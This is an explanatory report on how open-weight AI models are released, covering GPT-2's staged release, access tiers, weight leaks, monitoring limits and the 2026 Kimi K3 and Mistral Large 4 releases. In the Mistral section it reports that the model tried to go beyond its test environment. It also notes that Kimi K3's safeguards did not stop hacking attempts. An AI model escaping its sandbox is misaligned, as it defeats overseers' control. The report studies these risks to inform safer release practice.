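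Wallace and colleagues cautiously concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", but that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text either. The conclusion follows for general biology but is much less certain for the hazardous documents, since OpenAI never tried putting them back.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as writing offensive text, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

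Hacking depends partly on specialist facts but mostly on programming, which is one of the main things people want from a model. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but the model would still learn how software works and fails from ordinary code. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the product. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive and defensive hacking skills as an unsolved problem for filtering.

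The missing facts are also easy to supply. GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks, and no filter could have removed those fixes from its training data because they did not exist when the model was trained. The attacks depended on the model's skill at reading code and testing its ideas, which defenders need too.

Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative where developers train a model so that a dangerous ability is confined to a small group of weights, then delete those weights before publishing the model. Developers can keep the complete version for trusted users, such as security teams. To remove hacking ability this way, they would still have to decide which programming skills count as dangerous.

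## GPT-2 and staged release by model size

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with a page or so of mostly coherent text. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, on text from 8 million web pages, so it had no refusal training for anyone to remove. The company made the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, and at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three over the next nine months.

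| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector |

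(OpenAI's posts from February and May give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### Why the smallest version came first

*Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. The post did not mention a sequence of releases, and OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It announced the staged plan in May.

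The plan was meant to help OpenAI learn about larger versions from smaller ones, because they were variants of the same model and the text became more reliable as the size increased. OpenAI could see how people used one version, measure how the output changed with size, and use this evidence to decide about the next. The delay was also meant to give researchers time to work on ways to detect machine-written text, and to give the public time to become more suspicious of what it read.

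For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how soon others might publish something similar, how people were using the smallest version, and the demand for beneficial uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train an equivalent. In August, OpenAI said malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could still change its plans for the largest.

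OpenAI never said what result would have stopped a release. Solaiman and colleagues write that they had difficulty weighing harms against benefits before publication, and call for better ways to make such decisions.

### Watching for misuse

OpenAI divided possible attackers into three tiers:

1. people with little skill or money, who might have a political motive or simply be curious;
2. people with moderate programming skill, who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool;
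3. advanced persistent threats, which are highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It found people discussing misuse, including a few with explicit plans, but no direct misuse. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Before the final release, OpenAI found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for it.

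This is reasonable evidence about the first two tiers but weak evidence about the third, which Solaiman and colleagues considered the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. State-backed groups are unlikely to discuss their plans on public forums, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to countering them. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though it did not say for what purpose.

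The gap has limited importance for the release decision because a group with enough skill and money could train its own version. Withholding OpenAI's model would have done little to stop such a group. Solaiman and colleagues accept that staged release mainly affects attackers with low or moderate resources, who were also the ones OpenAI could observe.

### Giving researchers early access

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before it published them. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning.

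Some partners received the model itself and others a secure way to generate text from it. The legal agreement allowed only approved research and barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Partners' liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

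Each agreement took extensive negotiation, so it would be hard to include many more institutions. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. They also point out that every additional partner increases the risk of a leak and that private sharing can disadvantage researchers who lack the computing power to train a large model themselves.

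Researchers outside these agreements could still study text from the larger versions. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each version at each generation setting it had used, so anyone could build and test a detector for the largest version six months before its release. OpenAI later found that training a detector on a larger version's text and using it on text from smaller versions worked well, but the reverse worked less well. Without the samples, researchers would have had only the public models to train on, and their detectors would have been poorly suited to the next release.

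### Middlebury: fine-tuning for propaganda

The Middlebury researchers wanted to know whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda that kept to their ideology. They fine-tuned four copies, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing, and generated about 50 prompted texts from each, plus several dozen without a prompt.

Ideology is hard to score, so the researchers compared the most distinctive words in each set of texts and used software to group the texts by topic. The copies had quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and the texts fell into fairly clear ideological groups. The copies were not entirely consistent, however. The white supremacist copy, for example, produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual themes, apparently because one of its sources had set out such arguments to rebut them.

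The study showed that a group with a collection of its own writing could make GPT-2 imitate that writing. It did not test whether the generated text would persuade or recruit anyone. The researchers planned to survey experts and other readers but had not done so when OpenAI made its final decision.

They also tested a detector built on GROVER, a similar language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In a small sample, it detected far fewer texts from the fine-tuned copies than from the original GPT-2. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so the researchers argued that flags on even 1% or 2% of an account's posts would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. That argument depends on how rarely the detector flags human writing. If the rate is 1%, an account run entirely by people will also have about 1% of its posts flagged.

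### Cornell: does a larger model write more believable news?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran two rounds of surveys. In the first, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each of the three largest versions, and picked the most readable three or four. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible. Around 75% found the stories from each of the two larger versions credible, statistically similar to the result for real *Times* articles. OpenAI's August post reports a wider gap in one group of readers, with 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the *Times*.

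Choosing the best stories by hand resembles a propaganda operation with human editors, but it hides how often a model writes nonsense, so the second round removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray material such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

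| Version | Mean credibility score | Increase over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last increase was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. Slightly more readers gave full marks to the largest version's stories, 19 of 200 compared with 14 for the 774-million version. This matters if a propagandist can generate many stories and use only the best.

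Many readers who noticed mistakes still found the story plausible. Believability and clarity varied less between the versions than accuracy did. One reader of a story from the 355-million-parameter version, however, objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

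### How well software could detect GPT-2

OpenAI's first detector, which used only the words and pairs of words that appeared in a text, was less accurate for the largest version of GPT-2 than for the smallest. When half of the texts were human-written, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, it classified 88% of them correctly for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest and 93% for the largest.

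Fine-tuning also made GPT-2's text harder to detect. OpenAI tried to detect the text by using the original model to calculate how probable the words were, and this worked 83% to 85% of the time. The figure fell to 76% when the text came from a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

By November, OpenAI had built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to use alone, and had estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

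Suppose a site receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it will flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones. Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and account information such as how quickly an account posts and which other accounts share its IP address.

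### The decision to publish the largest version

Of the partner studies, Cornell's had the clearest influence on the final decision. OpenAI wrote that the study's scores made it "more inclined to release" the largest version, because the increase over the 774-million-parameter version seemed small. It also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues add that useful applications, such as code completion and grammar correction, gave them confidence that a larger model would bring further benefits.

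Middlebury's results and the detection research were reasons for more caution. OpenAI reported them alongside Cornell's results but did not explain why they mattered less. It may have thought that people could already fine-tune the public 774-million-parameter version for propaganda, though it did not say so.

OpenAI estimated marginal risk against its own previous release, which made the step to the largest version look small. The largest version scored only 0.19 points above the August release, but 0.84 above the May release. Most of the increase came with the 774-million-parameter August version, which OpenAI released before Kreps and McCain had finished the second round. OpenAI did have the first round's results by then, and said they made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

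By November, the decision also mattered less for safety because other groups had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### Students who copied GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and published the weights in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted code from GROVER and built a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's delay relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, that many others could copy it as they had, and that defenders needed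 large models to detect text from other large models.

Another student's attempt suggests that copying GPT-2 was not so simple. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and announced that he would publish it. Tests then showed that it was much worse than GPT-2. His *Addendum* reports a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and 202.29 on another standard test, compared with 36.51. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in the training had large effects. Leahy thought he could fix the problems, but after discussions with other researchers he decided not to publish the model, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

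In its February post, OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its work, and argued that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size version. The Brown students published theirs later that month. The delay kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months instead of nine. For the last two or three months, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

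The six months depended on other developers also holding back their models. GROVER's developers withheld their largest versions at first, Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane concludes that such controls are insecure when they rely on a scientific field that expects people to share their work. Developers also communicated poorly. Solaiman and colleagues say they often could not find out how far other groups had got, and the Brown students say they tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about technical details but could not reach them.

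Matching GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated in January 2026 that training a model of similar ability cost about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The argument over withholding GPT-2

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Packt Hub collected some of the reactions on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating the work.

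Hugh Zhang made a fuller case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that society has to restrict physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but can defend itself against deceptive ones by learning about them. He thought Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows people can alter photographs. He also thought GPT-2 wrote too incoherently to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

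Zhang later added a correction that weakens the second argument. He had looked at the wrong page of samples, and GPT-2's unselected text was much closer to the selected stories than he had believed. The Cornell surveys also suggest that people did not yet have the scepticism he was counting on, though they support his view that awareness was the defence people lacked. OpenAI also wanted the public to become more suspicious of text online. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for information.

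The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, did not say whether OpenAI should have published the model, but criticised how it had made the decision. OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing access to academics, who could have checked its claims. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it, but nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

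EFF and Zhang both worried that if a leading laboratory stopped sharing its models, commercial laboratories would have an excuse to do the same. AI research had advanced quickly because people shared models.

OpenAI's later steps addressed some of these criticisms. The partnerships gave some academics access, the August report explained OpenAI's reasoning in detail, and OpenAI eventually published the full model. But there were only four partners, far fewer than EFF had asked for, and OpenAI published the detailed assessment six months after the decision it was supposed to justify.

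The argument continued long after the release. In a 2025 post about its approach to safety, OpenAI suggested that its fears about GPT-2 had been overblown. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research and one of the 2019 report's lead authors, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses a more self-critical essay by Jack Clark, another of the report's authors. Clark compared predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but will probably get the timing wrong.

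The lack of visible misuse does not show who was right in 2019. The model may have been harmless, as critics argued, or the delay may have prevented misuse, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### What model size can still predict

Staging by size is most informative when the versions differ in little else. This was roughly true of GPT-2 when people used it unmodified, but fine-tuning could introduce other differences. Solaiman and colleagues cite Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest version to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. GROVER wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because its developers had trained it on news. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how to compare two such models' potential for misuse, especially after fine-tuning.

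Cornell researchers compared GPT-2 models of different sizes without fine-tuning them, while Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 but did not report how the results changed with model size. Neither study could therefore show whether a small, fine-tuned version might be more useful to a propagandist than the full model.

Later training now contributes much more to what a model can do, as OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for biology showed. A developer that staged a release by size could therefore misjudge the capabilities of both the published version and the one still withheld.

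Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small version of a model scores 30 on a dangerous task and a large version scores 45. Further training raises the small version's score to 50 and the large version's to 75. Once the developer publishes the small version, anyone able to do the training can get a model that scores higher than the large version does without it. If the developer compares only the scores before further training, it will also underestimate how much more capability it would release with the large version, because the gap between the two is 15 points before that training and 25 after.

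A small version may also fail every attempt at a difficult task, in which case the developer learns little about whether a version ten times larger would succeed. Credibility ratings changed gradually with size, so they were easier to extrapolate than the results of a hacking test in which all the smaller models score zero.

Staged release by size could still be useful if the developer fine-tuned every version in the same way and compared the results before publishing any of them. Publishing the smallest version would then let the developer learn things that no internal test can show, such as what software people build around the model and what they train it to do. The developer would have to wait long enough to find out, and competition makes waiting harder. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so a rival could easily publish an equivalent model before a nine-month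 staged release was finished.

In 2019, OpenAI's partners could study the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 for several months while OpenAI could still decide not to publish it, so they did not need to extrapolate from smaller models.

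## Staged release by level of access

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with the smallest. A developer can instead gradually widen access to a single model. It might offer the model through an API to a few organisations, then to everyone, and publish the weights last. Outsiders can then try the model the developer means to publish, so nobody has to use a small version to predict how a large one will behave.

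### Six levels of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access:

1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks in between.
3. **Hosted:** people use the model through a website or chat program and can do little except enter prompts and read the results.
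4. **Cloud or API:** people connect their own software to the model, and some services also let them fine-tune it.
5. **Downloadable:** people can obtain the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data.
6. **Fully open:** everything is available to everyone.

Staged release describes a change over time, while the other five items on this list describe what people can do at a given moment. Solaiman also treats the choice of who gets access as a separate decision. A developer can restrict a website, an API, or a download to selected users, or open any of them to the public. More open access allows more thorough research but gives the developer less control.

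Solaiman distinguishes the model from the material people need to assess its risks, such as test results and information about the training data. A developer can publish this material before releasing the weights, while there is still time for outsiders to object. She estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

### The stages Thinking Machines proposed

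In 2026, Thinking Machines proposed that a release begin with API access for a limited group, widen to monitored general use, then add hosted fine-tuning, and eventually reach open weights. Vetted safety researchers would also get "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internals. The company runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the hosted fine-tuning stage.

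A release would not have to go through every stage, and it might never reach the last. At each step, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supported. The proposal did not specify what evidence should justify a step, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the process or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised a fuller framework with access criteria and stop conditions. The last column of this table lists some possible criteria, based on what a developer could learn at each stage.

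| Stage | What users can do | What the developer learns | What it can withdraw | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access for vetted defenders | Look for flaws in their own systems | Which attacks the model makes possible and how long repairs take | Access, but not what users have learned | Defenders have repaired the most serious flaws |
| Monitored general use | Send prompts, subject to filters | Common uses, attempted misuse and ways around the filters | Access, for one user or everyone | The misuse seen would be tolerable without filters |
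| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data | What people want to change and how far training raises dangerous skills | Access, and any altered copies the provider holds | The worst fine-tuned version is well below the capability threshold |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | Study the model's internal workings | Hidden abilities and weak safeguards | Access, if no copy has left the developer's machines | Independent researchers confirm the developer's own findings |
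| Open weights | Anything their hardware allows | What people choose to publish or report | Nothing | – |

Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to responsible disclosure in computer security. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. The Electronic Frontier Foundation rejected the comparison for GPT-2, but it works much better for a model that finds software flaws, because manufacturers can fix those flaws.

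Fine-tuning lets defenders build tools as well as find flaws. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines argues that a hosted service preserves most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor customers, maintain guardrails and close accounts. This is true for a team adapting a model to a specialist task, but less so for a hospital that must keep records on its own machines or for anyone who fears losing access.

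### Two leaks

Every stage before publication depends on the weights not leaking. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release the image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, running it on hosted servers before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman concludes that developers need to guard against leaks during a staged release.

Meta took a greater risk in 2023 by sending the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon leaked. In a paper written before the leak, Solaiman explained that gating a download is unreliable because the developer cannot fully monitor whether people share their passwords, let others watch their screens or send the files to someone else. She still considers gating a useful barrier, and it does reduce the number of people who could leak a model.

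The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of passing on the weights, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance (q) of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients and 63% with 100. A developer that sends weights to 100 laboratories should assume that they will become public, and should finish any test that could stop the release before sending them. White-box researchers could instead work on the developer's own machines, which is less convenient for them but lets the developer end their access.

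### Sharing only part of a model

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to give people more access than an API provides without giving them a complete working copy of the model. In a split deployment, users run some layers of the model on their own machines and the developer runs the rest. Users cannot run the full model without the developer, so the developer can monitor how they use it and cut off access.

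An attacker might reconstruct the missing layers or train substitutes that imitate them. Attackers have the advantage when the hidden part is small. Researchers do not yet know how the difficulty of these attacks changes with the size of the model, the share that is hidden, or where the developer splits it. Split deployment is also slow because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the user's machine and the server have to exchange data for each piece.

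Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips and requires specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a developer could hand out an encrypted model and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. Existing tools are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful only in niche applications, if at all. For now, a developer that wants an intermediate stage will mostly have to choose between an API and hosted fine-tuning.

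### Whether people planning misuse would reveal themselves

Monitoring is useful only if the people the developer is worried about use the monitored service and behave there as they would in private. Casper and colleagues think hosted fine-tuning could come close to meeting these conditions. A developer that wants to know how people will misuse the open weights has reason not to restrict the data they train on. People with harmful aims would then have little reason to disguise their data, whereas they might do so on a service that blocked harmful data.

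This is only partly convincing, because people have other reasons to hide. The provider may know who is paying for an account and could report a customer who trains a model on weapons material. If the developer has announced that the weights will be public in two or three weeks, someone planning a serious attack could also avoid the service and lose little by waiting for a copy that nobody monitors.

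Casper and colleagues also want something different from Thinking Machines, which counts guardrails as an advantage of hosted fine-tuning. A provider that blocks harmful training learns less about what people would do without the block, but one that allows it is running a service that makes dangerous models. A reasonable compromise would be to let vetted testers train without restrictions on isolated machines and keep the guardrails for everyone else. The provider would then learn how dangerous the model could become from the testers, and what ordinary people want to do with it from public use.

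Monitoring can reveal common and careless misuse, such as fraud or abusive images, because many people attempt it and some make little effort to hide. It is much worse at ruling out rare, serious misuse. If the developer finds no cases among n users, and would detect a share d of any cases that occurred, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

Suppose 100,000 people use the hosted model, and the developer finds no serious misusers even though its monitoring would detect every one. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If 3 million people later use the open weights, as many as 90 of them could be serious misusers. If monitoring would catch only half of all cases, that limit rises to 180. Even 180 is too low a limit if the most dangerous people wait for the weights, because the hosted users are then unrepresentative.

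Finding misuse is more informative than finding none. If people misuse a model even though they know the provider is watching, the developer can expect at least as much misuse after publication.

### Kimi K3: eleven days between launch and weights

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Moonshot's countdown page, *Upcoming release* (Hugging Face, 2026), gave the date for the weights in advance and let people sign up for an email when they arrived. 230 people were waiting with less than two days to go. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the weights came out as promised, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes.

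The British and American governments' AI testing institutes used the interval to test Kimi K3's hacking skills. They published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it in August. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model was better at hacking than GLM 5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

| Test | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
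|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated network attack of 32 steps | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained the power to run any code on the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. But the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

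The public had this useful safety evidence before it had the weights. Z.ai, however, published the weights of GLM 5.2 on 16 June, 22 days before CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July.

But there is no sign that Moonshot's decision depended on the assessment. It had already set the date and kept to it after the institutes reported that the safeguards had failed to prevent hacking. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published a detailed technical report together with the weights, so outsiders could not use the report to argue for a delay. The countdown looks more like a product launch than a safety review, although Moonshot may have run its own tests.

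The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the institutes to running only some of their tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM 5.2 once the weights were public. By then, the results could help defenders prepare but could no longer affect the release. A developer could avoid this by giving government testers a secure copy of the weights during the hosted stage.

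### Mistral Large 4: testing a model that kept changing

The French company Mistral used the interval more deliberately. On 6 October 2026, it opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave 27 October as the planned date. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) covered the release that day.

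During those 23 days, Mistral monitored use of its public API and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also ran a private API, where cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities could use the same model with less moderation and greater hacking capabilities. This design is sensible because the second group worked with something closer to what an attacker could make of the weights. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters the model had tried to go beyond its test environment. He said the company had expected and prevented this.

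Mistral kept training the model between the preview and the public release. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, from 28% to 41%. Mistral had planned this from the start, and Journal du Net had reported that the open version should be even better because training was still under way. The vetted partners may have received newer versions along the way, but unless someone repeated the important tests on the final weights, part of the evidence comes from a weaker model. A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the model before the last round of tests or by testing again after any substantial training.

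Mistral reports that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with about 95% for the preview, and that this was the highest rate it measured among open models. This refusal rate is Mistral's most prominent safety figure, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights. According to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral also told companies running the model themselves to supply their own protections.

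The interval served both safety and commercial purposes. Mistral adjusted its safeguards based on what it saw on the live service, and news.at reports that the company acknowledged the model could make real attacks easier. During the same weeks, Mistral improved the product, gathered feedback from early customers and had security companies test the model's defensive skills. The release announcement includes a testimonial from one of them, the consultancy Booz Allen, praising the model's cost and its ability to find vulnerabilities.

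Outsiders often have to guess why a developer has delayed a release. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, it said it needed more safety tests, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* reported speculation among developers that the cause was a major technical problem. OpenAI later published the fine-tuning study of gpt-oss, which is better evidence of safety work than the delay.

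Mistral also sees an advantage in nobody being able to recall published weights. Stock told Journal du Net that copies across the internet would make it much harder for anyone to cut off access to the model. Mistral's customers had reason to care, since the United States had temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026. A hosted stage cannot give them this assurance, because it is useful for safety only while the developer can withdraw access.

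### Setting a stop condition

Moonshot and Mistral both announced their publication dates before outsiders had finished testing. A date doesn't specify what test results a model must achieve before publication, and a developer that has promised one will be embarrassed to miss it. The developer could instead announce an earliest date and say which results would postpone publication.

The Kimi K3 assessment shows how precise such a condition has to be. Suppose a developer had promised to withhold the weights if its model could complete the simulated network attack. Kimi K3 did so once in ten attempts, and the developer would have to decide whether one success counts. Ten attempts are also too few to apply a limit such as a 20% success rate, because the true rate could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%. The developer would have to specify the number of attempts, the computing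 budget for each and what to do when the range of uncertainty includes the limit. A cautious rule would delay publication until further attempts put the whole range below 20%. The condition should also apply to the most capable version that testers can produce by fine-tuning, not only to the version the developer releases.

Some findings should move a model to a different stage of release rather than prevent its publication. If defenders discover that the model can exploit common software, the developer can withhold the weights until the manufacturer has issued a fix. If the model is dangerous in biology, waiting a few weeks will probably achieve nothing, and the developer may have to retrain it without the dangerous material or keep it on its own servers.

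### Whether good testing makes stages unnecessary

A developer with excellent tests might not need staged release. If its tests brought out the most dangerous abilities anyone could add to the model, and the scores were still far below the threshold, a few weeks of API use would be unlikely to change the decision. If the scores were above the threshold, a few weeks without incident would not make the model safe to publish. Most new models are also only slightly better than public ones, so defenders have little new to prepare for.

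The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the tests. OpenAI admitted that it may have underestimated what others could turn gpt-oss into, and most developers do not run fine-tuning tests on their open models. Letting thousands of outsiders use a model before its full release can reveal abilities that the developer never thought to test. This stage is therefore most useful to developers whose own assessments are weak, provided they act on what they learn.

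Even if a developer knows exactly how dangerous a model is before publishing its weights, defenders still need time to fix the flaws it can find. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The case for a defenders' stage therefore gets stronger as models improve, whether or not the tests improve too.

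A rival can cut that time short:

time gained = the shorter of the developer's own delay and the time until someone else publishes an equally dangerous model

If a developer plans a 90-day stage and a rival publishes an equally capable model after 30 days, the remaining 60 days do little to protect anyone, and the developer could reasonably end the stage early. Mistral's release was close to this situation from the beginning, because attackers could already use two other open-weight models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws. In Mistral's own comparison, Mistral Large 4 scored 51%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57%.

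Thinking Machines accepts that stages have to move fast enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant, but a stage can also be too short to help anyone. If a manufacturer needs 30 days to fix a flaw and its customers need another 30 to install the update, a stage of 11 days, like Kimi K3's, or 23 days, like Mistral's, would end before the fix existed. To protect those customers, a developer would have to start the defenders' stage two months before publication. It can do this without delaying the release if it gives defenders access while it is still training and testing the model.

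## What developers do and what guidelines and laws require

Most developers of open-weight models report neither a test of a fine-tuned version nor a staged release. The broadest evidence is a review of 37 model families by Paskov and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's proposed approaches to evaluation, and at least 19 met none. The researchers argue that developers still rely on evaluations meant for closed models, and that these evaluations do not account for the risks specific to public weights.

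### What the most popular models' reports contain

A smaller survey by Casper and colleagues gives more detail about what is missing. In October 2025 they took the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a language model that year. They checked the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model for any mention of five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it, out of ten |
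|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after fine-tuning or other tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training meant to make safeguards survive tampering | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 |

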